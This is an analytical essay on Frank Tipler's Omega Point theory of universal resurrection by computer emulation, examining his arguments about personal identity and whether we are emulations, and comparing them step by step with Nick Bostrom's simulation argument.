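# Frank Tipler's Omega Point emulations and the simulation argument

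## How the Omega Point is supposed to emulate every possible human life

Frank Tipler, born in 1947, is an American mathematical physicist who has taught at Tulane University in New Orleans since 1981. His best-known work is the Omega Point theory, a speculative account of how intelligent life could survive to the end of time and bring back the dead.

The Omega Point is Tipler's name for the final state of a collapsing universe, in which the total amount of computation becomes infinite. He identifies it with God. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), he offered the idea as an answer to questions that the German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg had put to scientists, and he expanded it into a book, *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). The book's central claim is universal resurrection, in which everyone who has died will live again as a program on the computers of the far future. Tipler also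 asked whether we might already be such programs, a question that most readers now connect with the simulation argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003.

### Life as computation

Tipler defines a living being as anything that codes information which natural selection preserves, and he accepts that this makes automobiles alive. He defines a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, which means that someone could converse with it at length without being able to tell it from a human being. In his view, the soul is such a program and the brain is the computer it runs on. The definition does not require carbon or cells, so the same person could in principle run on other hardware. Anyone who thinks that consciousness needs a living brain will reject this. Tipler replies that we also judge other humans by conversation, and that if a machine behaved for years as though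 it were conscious, we should judge it conscious too.

If life is information processing, it lasts forever when the processing never ends. Tipler requires at least one history along which processing continues to the end of time. The total amount of information processed within the region that can send signals to that history must be infinite. The amount stored must also grow without limit, because a computer with a fixed memory has a finite number of states and would eventually repeat itself.

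All of this would take a finite number of years. Tipler measures the length of a life by its thoughts, and infinitely many thoughts fit into a finite time if they come ever faster. A mind that spent half the remaining time on each thought would never have a last one, even though the universe would end at a definite time by the clock.

Energy limits how much information life can store, because storing a bit irreversibly takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature. If P is the power available and T the temperature, life can store infinitely many bits only if P/T, added up over all the time that remains, is infinite. A universe that expands forever cools down, so each bit takes less energy, but the expansion also spreads any civilisation over ever greater distances. In some of these universes, signals between opposite sides of the civilisation eventually require more energy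 than it has. In others, the expansion is too fast for large enough structures to form.

Tipler therefore needs a closed universe, one of finite volume whose gravity eventually stops the expansion and reverses it. As the universe shrinks, its temperature rises without limit, and processing each bit takes more energy. The collapse can supply that energy. If the universe shrinks faster in one direction than in the others, radiation becomes hotter in that direction, and the temperature difference can do work, as in a steam engine. The available energy grows without limit as the universe nears its end.

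Most collapsing universes would still not meet Tipler's requirements, because their regions lose contact with one another before the end. To prevent this, the universe must flatten along one axis, far enough for light to travel right round it in that direction, then recover its shape and flatten along another axis, and repeat this infinitely many times. Each flattening has to shrink the universe by a factor of about 70. Tipler concedes that such a sequence is extremely unlikely to happen by itself, so he supposes that life will steer the collapse. Einstein's equations are chaotic, which means small pushes can have enormous effects, but he leaves largely open how anyone would do the pushing. Life must first have spread through the whole universe, starting with intelligent robot probes, by the time of greatest expansion, roughly a million trillion years from now. At the end, life would be everywhere,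 control all matter and energy, and hold unlimited information, which is why Tipler calls the final state omnipresent, omnipotent and omniscient.

Tipler assumes that life lasts forever, partly because he finds the alternative ugly, but he also draws predictions from this assumption. The book predicts a mass of 185 gigaelectronvolts for the top quark, a heavy elementary particle, and 220 for the Higgs boson, each give or take 20. It also predicts that the universe is now expanding at 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec or less. The top quark turned out to have a mass of about 173, within his range. But the Higgs boson, discovered in 2012, has a mass of about 125, and measurements of the expansion rate mostly fall between 67 and 73. Tipler was also less committed to the theory than the book's opening pages suggest. Graham Oppy, in *Colonising the Galaxies*, points to a late chapter in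 which Tipler calls himself an atheist and writes that he does not believe in the Omega Point but considers it a viable scientific theory.

### Simulation and emulation

Tipler uses "simulation" to mean a computer model that reproduces some features of a thing and how they change over time. He asks the reader to imagine a crude simulation of a city full of people. Programmers add detail until every atom in every inhabitant has a counterpart in the program and the model city develops exactly as the real one does. The simulation is then an emulation, which matches every property of the original. (In the 1989 paper he wrote only of "perfect" simulations.) When he wrote the book, computers were the only things anyone had emulated.

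Emulated people would have every reason to think that they exist. They would reflect on their own thoughts and find the objects around them solid, and any test they tried would come out as it does for us. Tipler then applies the Identity of Indiscernibles, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz's rule that things which cannot be told apart in any way are the same thing, and concludes that an emulation of a person is that person. The resurrection depends on this step, which is open to doubt. A perfect model of a rainstorm would wet the emulated people, on Tipler's account, but it would leave the computer room dry, so someone outside could easily tell it from a real storm.

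### Raising the dead by brute force

One way to emulate the dead would be to reconstruct their lives from light that left the Earth while they were alive. Light that left a thousand years ago is still travelling, and in a universe that ends in a single point, all such light eventually arrives there. Minds near the end could collect it. In the 1989 paper, Tipler warned that he had ignored how matter blocks light and how light loses detail on the way, so he could not say how much anyone would recover.

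His other method needs no record of any individual. The minds of the far future would emulate every possible human being, and everyone who ever lived would be among them. This works only if the number of possible human beings is finite, and to show that it is, Tipler uses the Bekenstein bound, a limit from quantum physics on how much information a region can hold. The uncertainty principle prevents anyone from fixing a particle's position and momentum together beyond a certain precision. Two arrangements that differ by less than this do not count as different states, so a system of limited size and energy has a limited number of them. As a formula, the information in a sphere is at most

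3 × 10^43 bits × mass in kilograms × radius in metres.

A human being weighs less than 100 kilograms and fits inside a sphere one metre in radius, so it can contain at most 3 × 10^45 bits of information. The number of possible states is two raised to that power, or roughly 10^(10^45), a one followed by 10^45 zeros. The same calculation for the visible universe gives about 10^123 bits and 10^(10^123) possible states.

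These figures are upper limits, and they count differences far too fine for anyone to notice. Tipler also made a coarser count in the 1989 paper, estimating that human genes allow 10^(10^6) distinct people, each of whose brains could hold any of 2^(10^15) sets of memories. The product of these numbers is a one followed by some 300 trillion zeros, which is tiny compared with the other two figures.

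The argument requires only that these figures be finite, and they all are. Storing every possible state of the visible universe would take at most about 10^(10^123) bits. If storage capacity grows without limit, that amount eventually becomes a trivial share of the total. Capacity in Tipler's model grows roughly in inverse proportion to the time remaining, so there would be room for all possible visible universes only in about the last 10^(−10^123) of a second. He does not consider this a problem, because the minds involved would be thinking at a matching speed. He also expects the dead to return much earlier if a good likeness of their personalities is enough. They would notice no delay either way, because they would not exist in the meantime.

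Quantum mechanics gives Tipler a further reason to emulate everybody. The no-cloning theorem rules out a machine that can copy an arbitrary quantum state, but it allows one that produces a particular state specified in advance. If a woman died in one of 10^(10^45) possible states and nobody can find out which, the way to be certain of recreating her is to build and run a device for every state. People also become entangled with their surroundings, meaning their quantum states can no longer be described separately. An exact copy of one person may therefore require a copy of everything around her, which is why Tipler shows that the Omega Point would have the capacity to emulate a whole visible universe.

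The method brings back people who never lived along with those who did. Tipler sees no moral problem in this because he accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible history really happens, so people who never lived in our history lived in some other one. However, the full catalogue would contain each dead person together with every variant of that person who remembers a different childhood, and nothing in it would identify the one who had actually lived. Tipler replies that the resurrected would not care which history they came back in, so long as they came back, but a widow hoping to meet her husband again might care a good deal which version of him she met.

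### Whether the copy is the person

Emulating a dead person counts as resurrection only under the pattern theory of identity, which holds that a person is a pattern of information, so an exact later copy is the same person. The rival view is that identity requires physical continuity, such as the unbroken bodily history that connects an adult to the baby they once were.

The British philosopher Antony Flew argued against Tipler that no replica, however perfect, could be the same person as its original, and that punishing a replica for the original's sins would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for what the other had done. Tipler answers that twins are a poor comparison, since their memories differ as much as any two people's do. He adds that the law treats an exact copy of a computer program as the same program, so someone who uses a copy without paying can be held liable.

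Tipler puts more weight on an argument from physics. If two containers each hold a cubic metre of gas at atmospheric pressure, and the gases differ in any respect, mixing them can yield about 140,000 joules of useful energy, enough to run a 40-watt bulb for about an hour. If both gases are oxygen, mixing them yields nothing. This result makes sense only if molecules in the same quantum state are completely interchangeable. Tipler reasons that people are quantum systems too, so two people in the same quantum state are the same person.

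The physics is sound, but Tipler concludes too much from it. Two oxygen molecules in the same state are interchangeable, but there are still two of them, with twice the mass of one. Likewise, two people in the same state would still be two people, even if nobody could tell them apart, so the physics doesn't answer Flew's question about guilt. An emulated human being is also a pattern inside a computer, whose matter is in a very different quantum state from that of a living body. Tipler therefore has to assume that an emulated state counts as the real thing before he can apply the argument from quantum mechanics.

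Tipler's fallback argument is more persuasive. We survive from day to day without keeping the same matter, since the body keeps exchanging its atoms for others from food. We don't keep exactly the same pattern either, because we age, and memory stores fragments from which the brain rebuilds the rest, sometimes wrongly. If we survive these changes, a copy that is equally faithful should also count as survival. Flew partly conceded the point at a meeting at Tulane in 1990. He said that under present usage nobody could call the emulation the same person, but that if such emulations really were going to exist, it would be reasonable to stretch the term, much as an English court had once decided that a seaplane was a ship. He still did not believe that the technology would ever arrive.

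### Why anyone would bother, and what the dead would get

Tipler expects the dead to return first as a by-product of research. He thinks life near the end of the universe will need ever more knowledge to survive, including knowledge of history. He compares this with biologists trying to recreate the simplest early forms of life to learn how life began. But researchers could switch an emulation off when they finished with it, so he needs another reason to expect them to keep it running.

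Tipler uses game theory to argue that the Omega Point would keep humanity alive. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had shown that self-interested players who expect to meet repeatedly tend to do best by cooperating with anyone who has not just cheated them. The easiest way to follow this policy is to be generous to everybody whenever that takes few resources. In a universe whose parts never lose contact, every mind can expect to deal with every other infinitely often, and once computers are large enough, keeping all of humanity alive takes almost none of their capacity. Tipler then borrows a definition of altruism from the economist Gary Becker, in which one person treats another's welfare as an end in itself, and concludes that we shall probably live forever because the Omega Point loves us.

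Tipler admits that the argument is not rigorous. Its weak point is that cooperation succeeds in Axelrod's games because the other player can retaliate, whereas the resurrected, as Tipler notes, could neither give anything in return for their immortality nor enforce it. They would depend on a habit of kindness that the strong had formed in dealing with each other. In 1989 Tipler was more cautious, writing that he could not say whether the Omega Point would choose to run such simulations, though the drive for total knowledge seemed to require them.

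In the book, Tipler describes a comfortable life. The dead wake in improved bodies, free of disease and unable to die again, in whatever surroundings suit them. They can meet their ancestors and descendants, each at any age, and those who want sex will have it with the best-matched partner logically possible. The Omega Point would teach a man blind from birth to see gradually, because he has built his whole personality around touch and hearing, and suddenly giving him sight would make him someone else. The wicked would go through a purgatory, or might not return at all. Animals would get eternal life only if their minds, like ours, could expand without limit, although Tipler makes an exception for pets because their owners will want them.

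The remaining obstacle is that an emulated person's memory would eventually fill up. Tipler estimates that a human brain can hold about 10^15 bits, enough for roughly a thousand years of experience. After that, the Omega Point could enlarge the person's memory, guide them to a final state of perfection, or absorb them into its own mind.

### Replayed lives and continued lives

The emulated dead might relive their old lives or pick up where they left off, and the difference matters especially for the question of whether we might be emulations now. Tipler allowed both in 1989. The philosopher John Hick had objected that an eternity consisting only of this life, seen again from God's point of view, would be a terrible gift to anyone whose life had been stunted. Tipler replied that the Omega Point would choose whether to merely replay the lives of the resurrected or let them go on developing.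 The emulation need not repeat any of the past. It could start from the memories a person had at death, or ten years before it, in a body of any age.

The book repeats this passage almost word for word, and its description of heaven covers only continued lives. But Tipler's account still includes replays. He holds that studying our present lives closely enough would amount to emulating them, and he thinks future minds will almost certainly simulate all the pasts that could have led to them. On his account, then, future minds would replay our lives for research and continue them out of kindness. A replayed person would go through the original life, including death, with no sign that it had happened before.

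### The physics since 1994

The physicist David Deutsch, the theory's ablest defender, supported the physics of the Omega Point in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) but rejected the religious conclusions. A year later astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, driven by dark energy, and in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) Deutsch wrote that observation had ruled the theory out. Tipler still defends it. He came to argue that intelligent life will itself force the collapse, and in a defence that appears in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, on the science writer John Horgan's website, he maintains that life must be there to the very end, guiding the universe so that no region loses contact with the rest. Recent results have made a collapse somewhat easier to imagine. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a galaxy survey in Arizona, reported signs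 that dark energy is weakening, though the evidence falls short of what physicists require for a discovery. The expansion would reverse only if dark energy's overall effect changed from repulsion to attraction. In 2025 the physicist Henry Tye and two colleagues fitted a model of that kind to the data, and in it the universe ends in a crunch about 20 billion years from now. Even this would not be the collapse Tipler needs, because his theory requires space to be closed, which the weakening of dark energy does not show, and requires life to have filled the universe before the contraction begins, for which he allowed something like a million trillion years.

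## Tipler's question whether we are emulations ourselves

Tipler raised the question while trying to prove that God exists. Immanuel Kant had objected to such proofs that existence is not a property in the way that size and colour are, so nobody can show that a thing exists merely by analysing the idea of it. In Chapter VIII of the book, Tipler uses computer science to try to get round this objection and show that the universe, and the Omega Point with it, necessarily exists. He spends only a few lines of the argument on whether we might ourselves be emulations. He had already published most of the argument, in nearly the same words, in 1989.

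### From a simulated city to a simulated universe

The argument starts with the emulated city, whose people cannot run any test that would reveal the computer. Tipler then imagines a computer that emulates the whole physical universe and everyone in it. The people inside would be "only a sequence of numbers being tossed around inside a computer". They could never find this out, because nothing they did inside the program would bring them into contact with the machine. Tipler asks how we know we are not in the same position, and answers that we obviously can't know.

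This follows because Tipler assumes that an emulation matches the original perfectly. If every test we can run would give the same result for emulated people, no test can tell us whether we are emulated. A simulation that used less computation by leaving out some of the detail might be detectable, but he doesn't discuss that case here.

Emulated people could also learn that they are emulations if someone told them. In the afterlife Tipler describes, the Omega Point can speak to the resurrected and teach them about the world outside their simulation, and their bodies cannot die a second time. No one has taught us this way and we still die, so if we are emulations, we are probably replaying an original life and have not yet reached the afterlife.

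### One universe, however many copies

Tipler goes further than the sceptical conclusion that we can't know whether we are emulations. He says that we obviously exist, whatever we are made of. If a perfect emulation of the universe is possible, he argues, we should apply the Identity of Indiscernibles and treat the universe and all its emulations as one thing. The rule, as he states it, covers only things that nobody could tell apart at any time by any means, even in principle. He regards it as a law of physics because of evidence such as the interchangeability of gas molecules.

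If Tipler is right, there is no fact about whether we live in the original or in a copy. He can therefore write, without any sign of alarm, that we are now having "simulated thoughts and simulated feelings".

### Levels of implementation

In the book, Tipler adds a paragraph that the 1989 version of the argument lacks. It rests on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer, including itself. One computer can therefore contain an emulated computer, which contains another, and so on without limit. These are the levels of implementation, and a higher level is one further from the hardware. (Tipler is not consistent about this. He also writes of "uploading" the resurrected out of their simulation to a higher level, the universal mind, which by his own definition ought to be lower.)

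The machines at the higher levels run as before if the hardware is replaced with something completely different, provided the replacement can run them at the same speed. The replacement need not be electronic, and one of Tipler's examples is a computer made of billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other. Even the speed would not matter for a sealed-off universe, since its clocks would slow down along with everything else.

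Tipler places one restriction on the hardware. He believes that free choices are undetermined at the deepest level of physics, so a perfect emulation of a person must have access to the random quantum fluctuations at that level. A purely deterministic computer would not be enough, although the people inside the emulation could hardly tell real randomness from a good imitation.

Tipler then treats these levels as levels of reality and calls the lowest one ultimate reality. He writes that we cannot know whether our universe is that lowest level. This is his clearest statement that we might be living inside a computer, but it fits badly with his argument that a universe and its emulation are one thing. If they are, it makes no sense to wonder which of them we are in.

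A few pages later he defines "ultimate physical reality" as the lowest level that observers could in principle reach, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. If we could never reach the computer, our universe would count as ultimate physical reality even though a computer was running it. If we could reach it, our universe would no longer be indiscernible from one that no computer was running.

### A simulation without a computer

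Tipler still has to show that a program could match the universe. An ordinary program is a rule for turning one sequence of whole numbers into the next. If the universe consisted of separate units and moved forward in separate steps of a single shared time, some program would match it exactly. But current physics describes it with continuous fields, and the version of quantum cosmology that Tipler accepts has no single time for the whole universe. No satisfactory theory of a continuous computer existed when he wrote.

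Tipler responds by widening the definition of a perfect simulation, so that one exists if the universe corresponds, point for point, to some consistent set of mathematical ideas. This condition holds if the universe has a complete and consistent description, even if no mind could ever find it. Nobody has to run the simulation, because a program is only a starting sequence and a rule, and both are mathematical objects. Since Tipler identifies the universe with its perfect simulation, he concludes that the universe is fundamentally a concept.

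The wider definition makes Tipler's claim easier to accept, but it changes what he was claiming, because by a "gigantic computer" that we might unknowingly be inside, he meant a machine. A universe can have a consistent mathematical description without any machine running it, so even if we knew that ours had one, we would be no closer to knowing whether we are emulated. Tipler returns to machines only in the next chapter, with his argument from the Bekenstein bound.

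### Why the universe has to exist

Not every mathematical idea is a physical universe, so Tipler needs a way to pick out the ones that are. He proposes that a simulation exists physically if it is complex enough to contain beings who think and feel. For him, existence means that such beings think and feel themselves to exist. Existence is then a property after all, though only of very complex things. A universe with people in it has this property by definition, unlike the hundred coins in Kant's example, and so exists necessarily. Many other universes exist in the same way, including some in which we act slightly differently. This doesn't trouble Tipler, who already accepts many worlds.

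Tipler then asks what would happen if a simulated universe stopped tomorrow. If nothing inside it gave a reason for it to stop, it would match the start of a longer simulation that carries on. Tipler treats the two as identical and concludes that the universe would continue. On this reasoning, the inhabitants of a simulated universe would have nothing to fear from someone switching it off. Yet two chapters later he argues at some length that the Omega Point would be too generous to erase the resurrected. That generosity would hardly matter if erasing a simulation could not end the lives in it.

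He derives the Omega Point by the same method. If a universe in which life lasts forever is logically coherent, then it exists, and so does its final state. In the book he goes further and argues that a history in which life died out would cease to exist physically when the last observer died. He concludes that the laws of physics must allow life to continue forever.

Internet Infidels' *Tipler*, a secularist website's long critical review of the book, objects that the universe contained no life for most of its past. Tipler answers that the Omega Point observes the early universe from the ultimate future, much as God, in George Berkeley's philosophy, keeps an unwatched tree in existence by perceiving it. But if later observers can sustain a lifeless past, it is hard to see why earlier observers could not sustain a lifeless future.

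### Whether the emulation and the original are one thing

All of this depends on treating a universe and its emulation as the same thing. An emulation needs a computer with memory and a supply of energy, and the original does not. On Tipler's account, the computers exist near the end of time, inside the universe whose past they emulate, so the emulation starts long after the events it copies. The minds running it could easily tell the two apart. Tipler's rule covers only things that nobody could ever distinguish by any means, so it does not cover a universe and its emulation.

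Tipler makes a weaker claim when he discusses the physics. He says that no experiment could distinguish the emulation from the original if the apparatus had to fit inside the visible universe. That would show that the people inside cannot know which they are in, but not that the emulation and the original are the same.

Tipler could reply that only the internal structure of a universe counts. *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory* (Birtel, 1995) offers some support for this. It explains that for Tipler, being consists of all possible consistent relationships, and existence belongs to those that can be observed. Birtel asks critics to judge the resurrection by these categories rather than their own. If a thing is only its relationships, a copy that preserves them all might seem complete, but the emulation also has a relationship to the computer that runs it, which the original lacks.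 The two therefore differ even on Tipler's terms.

Graham Oppy, in *Colonising the Galaxies*, disputes an earlier step, Tipler's claim that the emulated people exist as far as they can tell. Oppy thinks an emulation is a perfect representation of a person that contains no flesh and blood. Nothing in the computer is conscious, in his view, so no emulated person can judge whether they exist. He therefore thinks that Tipler's question makes no sense. People who wonder whether they are dreaming or are brains in vats doubt that their experiences are accurate, but do not doubt that they themselves are real. Oppy calls the idea that one might be only a representation "utterly incoherent".

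If Oppy is right, we can know that we are not emulations, because we are conscious and they are not. But he treats the claim that emulations are not conscious as obvious and gives little argument for it. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on how a system works, and not on what it is made of, will disagree. Unlike a written description, a running emulation has parts that act on one another, as the parts of a brain do. Oppy is more willing to consider that a working copy of a person might return as a robot, though he doubts it would be the same person. It is not clear why a program could think when it controlled a metal body but not when it controlled a simulated one.

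A better objection, from the Internet Infidels review, is that Tipler confuses being exactly alike with being one and the same. Suppose a freak of nature produced a perfect copy of Tipler in a Louisiana bayou. The copy would have no legal claim to his family or his fortune. Similarly, the review notes that two people who each have a copy of a word processor have the same program, but two copies of it.

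The same distinction applies to universes. An original and its emulation might be the same universe in the sense that those two people have the same program. But that doesn't answer someone who asks whether they are living in an emulation, because they want to know which copy they are in.

### The estimate Tipler did not make

Tipler says that we cannot know whether we are emulations. In the next chapter, on the resurrection, he points out that raising the dead by brute force would mean creating more people than ever lived in our history. But he does not estimate how likely we are to be emulated, either there or in the chapter on the afterlife.

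He had most of what he needed for such an estimate. In those later chapters he argues that future minds will almost certainly simulate every past that could have led to them, and that they will eventually have room for every possible visible universe. They could also give each resurrected person a private universe containing ten billion copies of the Earth. If they did all this, emulated people would vastly outnumber the originals in any one history, though Tipler does not say how many of them would live lives like ours.

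Tipler comes closest to this question when he discusses why God permits suffering. If the next life is so much better, one might ask why anyone has to go through this one. He answers that our present life is logically necessary, because emulations indistinguishable from ourselves have to live it. This assumes that some emulated people have lives just like ours, including the pain, but he draws no conclusion about whether we are likely to be among them.

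Tipler's use of the Identity of Indiscernibles may explain why. If a universe and all its emulations are one thing, they can't be counted separately, so it makes no sense to ask how likely we are to be in a copy.

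## Bostrom's argument and Tipler's compared step by step

Tipler concluded that we cannot know whether we are emulations. Bostrom asks how likely it is, and he answers by counting people. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), he considers "posthuman" civilisations, which have acquired most of the technology that known physics allows. Such a civilisation could run ancestor-simulations, each covering the entire mental history of humankind. Bostrom argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

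1. Almost no civilisation at our level of development reaches the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom restated the argument in *The Simulation Argument* (2009), using "technological maturity" instead of a posthuman stage. The new term is clearer because the argument depends on what a civilisation can build.

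### The formula and the indifference principle

Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that mature, f_I the fraction of those that run ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. For every original history there are then f_P × f_I × N simulated ones, so the fraction of people who live in simulations is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1).

If 1% of civilisations mature (f_P), 1% of those run ancestor-simulations (f_I), and each of these runs a million (N), there are 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for each original one, so 100/101, or about 99%, of histories are simulated. When N is enormous, this fraction can be small only if f_P or f_I is extremely close to zero, which gives Bostrom's three propositions.

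Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, corrected a mistake in this reasoning. The formula counts histories, so it gives the right fraction of people only if the simulated histories contain about as many people as the others. Suppose one civilisation matures after 100 million people have lived and simulates its history ten times, while another dies out after 98.9 billion people have lived. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 5/6, but only 1 billion of the 100 billion people, or 1%, live in simulations.

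One of their two repairs is to assume that the populations of simulating and other civilisations do not differ by an astronomical factor. If simulating civilisations have about 100 billion people before they mature, the others would have to last some 100 million years, with 20 billion people alive at a time, to have a million times as many. The other repair is to count only people at a particular point in history, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. No history contains more than one such person, whatever its total population.

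Bostrom uses his bland indifference principle to get from a fraction of people to a probability for any one of them. Under this principle, if a fraction x of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and nothing we know makes our own experiences more or less likely to be simulated, our credence that we are simulated should be x. He compares this with a genetic sequence that x% of people carry and that has no noticeable effects. Someone who has not had a DNA test should put the chance of carrying it at x%, even though everyone's life is different. Bostrom adds that if nearly everyone lived in a simulation and everyone bet that they did, nearly everyone would win.

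The simulation argument establishes only that at least one of the three propositions is true. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a simulation. Someone who expects civilisations to destroy themselves can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three propositions. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 paper by Bostrom as giving the hypothesis a probability of about 20%. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives it a "substantial probability" but no number.

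Bostrom starts by trusting the scientific evidence about computers, and argues that it gives us a reason to change our minds about whether we live in a simulation. He denies that his argument is a new version of the old worry that we might be brains in vats. People who raise that worry start from doubt and ask how we could remove it, which is close to how Tipler raises his question.

### What must be true of minds

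Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it ran a program that copied a brain's computational structure in fine detail, for example down to individual synapses. He does not need Tipler's view that anything able to pass the Turing test is a person. Someone who thinks a machine could hold a perfect conversation and feel nothing would reject Tipler's view but could accept Bostrom's assumption. They should then accept that Tipler's emulated people are conscious too, because an emulation copies everything in the brain, including the synapses.

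Tipler also needs the pattern theory of identity. Bostrom does not, because his argument is about whether we are living in a simulation, and that does not depend on whether a simulated person is someone who lived before.

### Computing power and precision

Both men use the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, which he extrapolated from the retina. Tipler gives it as 10^13 operations a second and Bostrom as 10^14. Bostrom also considers a higher estimate of up to 10^17, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. He multiplies these speeds by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and concludes that simulating all of human history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The product is actually about ten times larger, but he allows for errors of several orders of magnitude. He cites another author's estimate that a computer with the mass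 of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations a second. Such a computer could run the million simulations in the example above in well under a minute.

Tipler's kind of emulation could take vastly more computation. He calculates from the laws of quantum mechanics that a person weighing 100 kilograms can change state at most 4 × 10^53 times a second. If each change took one operation, Bostrom's planet-sized computer would need more than 12,000 years to emulate one second of one life. Tipler expects the real rate to be much lower, but the infinite total of computation in his theory would be enough even for the maximum rate. Bostrom's argument needs only large finite computers, so the accelerating expansion of the universe, a serious problem for Tipler's argument, does not affect it.

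Bostrom's simulation needs so little computing power because his simulators leave out details that nobody would notice. They can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant galaxies in a highly compressed form. When someone is about to look through an electron microscope, the simulators can detect this intention in the person's brain and fill in the detail in time. They may have to simulate computers down to individual logic gates, because people can check the results. If someone still notices an error, the simulators can edit that person's memories, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

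Tipler and Bostrom therefore have different reasons for thinking that the people inside could not discover that their world is simulated. Tipler's emulated world matches the original exactly, so there is no difference to detect. Bostrom's simulated world has many gaps, but the simulators hide them well enough that its inhabitants don't notice. Tipler could not use the Identity of Indiscernibles to argue that such a world is the same world as the original, because the two differ in many ways.

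Bostrom thinks that even if someone could simulate a universe in full detail, we would be unlikely to live in such a simulation, because the same computing power could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones. This assumes that computing power is scarce. Tipler thinks it eventually won't be, so his future minds would not have to choose between detailed and simplified simulations.

### Who would be simulated, and why

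An ancestor-simulation contains the people of one history or some variation on it, while Tipler's brute-force method covers every possible human being. Bostrom also considers simulations of a single person, in which everyone else is simulated only well enough to seem real. Most simulated people would live in single-person simulations only if there were about 100 billion of them for every ancestor-simulation. In the FAQ, Bostrom says it is unclear whether any indifference principle covers observers whose experiences differ greatly. This matters for Tipler's method because many of the possible people it covers would lead lives quite unlike ours.

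Tipler has to explain why the minds of the far future would want to raise the dead. Bostrom's argument requires only that a few people in a small share of civilisations want to run ancestor-simulations, and many people today would run them if they could. But Bostrom also suggests reasons why nobody might want to, and two of them count against Tipler. Posthumans might be so intelligent that they would learn almost nothing from simulating us, whereas Tipler expects the first resurrections to come from historical research. They might also decide that simulating human history is wrong because of the suffering in it. An Omega Point that loves us would have all the more reason to give the dead new lives without putting anyone through the old ones again.

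Bostrom doubts that such a moral ban would work everywhere. Almost every civilisation would have to reach the same view and then stop all its members from breaking the rule. That requirement is easier to meet in Tipler's universe, where life ends up as something close to a single mind and one decision could rule out all replays.

### Whether it will happen

Tipler assumes that life will last forever and says that, if it does, the resurrection will happen. Bostrom makes no such prediction. His paper ends with the claim that our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor-simulation unless we are living in a simulation ourselves.

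Tipler expects our descendants to simulate us. If he is right, and if other civilisations at our level tend to do the same in large numbers, Bostrom's first two propositions are false and the third must be true. Tipler's conclusion that we cannot know whether we are emulated would then be too weak, because we ought to think it very likely that we are, even though we could not be certain.

### Levels, gods and an afterlife

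Bostrom allows for stacks of simulated computers like Tipler's levels of implementation, so our simulators might be simulated, and so might theirs. Unlike Tipler, he also draws a conclusion about our own position. If we ever ran ancestor-simulations, that would be strong evidence against the first two propositions, and we would have to conclude that we were living in a simulation too.

For Bostrom, though, each extra level of simulation requires more computation from the computer at the bottom, which has to run all the others. The extra computation would not matter at Tipler's Omega Point, but Bostrom thinks simulators might shut a simulation down when its inhabitants were about to become posthuman and start running large simulations of their own. In the FAQ he adds that they could end the simulated civilisation without necessarily ending the people in it.

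Bostrom notes that simulators would be rather like gods. They would have created our world, and they could see everything in it and break its physical laws. An afterlife would be a real possibility, and they might reward or punish us for our behavior. Even the people at the lowest level could not be sure that nobody was simulating them, so everyone would have some reason to behave well. But the simulators would be natural beings, subject to the physics of their own world and perhaps to simulators of their own. Bostrom says they might well be finite, unlike the Omega Point.

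Tipler holds that the suffering in this life is logically necessary. Bostrom instead mentions a solution to the problem of suffering that he calls farfetched, in which simulators skip the painful parts of our lives and give us false memories of them. He remarks that nobody could believe this while in pain.

Tipler offers the hope of eternal life, while Bostrom says that the practical consequences of living in a simulation are "not all that radical". Bostrom argues that ordinary scientific study of the world is still the best guide to how any simulators have arranged it, so we should go on making plans for tomorrow.

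### Putting Tipler's emulations into Bostrom's formula

Neither Tipler's book nor Bostrom's paper combines the two arguments. The calculations below test how the two fit together, and neither man is responsible for the results.

To count copies, we have to set aside Tipler's view that a universe and its emulation are one thing. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world.

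If future minds replay each life in a single history R times, the fraction of lives that are simulated is R/(R + 1). One replay gives a half, and a million give 99.9999%. This is the easiest case for the bland indifference principle, because replayed people have exactly the same experiences as the originals.

Tipler's replays lie in the remote future, but this does not help a person tell whether they are in one, because a replayed person sees the same date on the calendar as the original did. Bostrom makes a similar point about the suggestion that we might belong to an early generation, before anyone has run a simulation. This is possible, but if everyone in our position assumed it and most of them were simulated, most of them would be wrong.

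Tipler gives better reasons for expecting one replay than many. A mind that wanted to know about a past life could emulate it once and keep the record. Running it again would teach that mind nothing new unless chance made things turn out differently. Unlimited computing power would make many replays possible, but it doesn't follow that anyone would run them.

The brute-force method could also raise the simulated fraction by producing many variants of each of us. If we count these variants as people with experiences like ours, the fraction is close to one even if nobody runs any life twice.

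The result changes if the dead only continue their lives and never replay them. Bostrom and Kulczycki require that we have no other information showing that we are outside a simulation, and in this case our mortality and our ignorance of any resurrection would be such information. This evidence would not be conclusive, because the Omega Point could resurrect people with memories from before their deaths, in surroundings that Tipler says could be indistinguishable from the old ones. Those people would share our evidence until something revealed the resurrection. But unless many people spent a long time unaware of it, they would add little to the number of simulated people who share our evidence.

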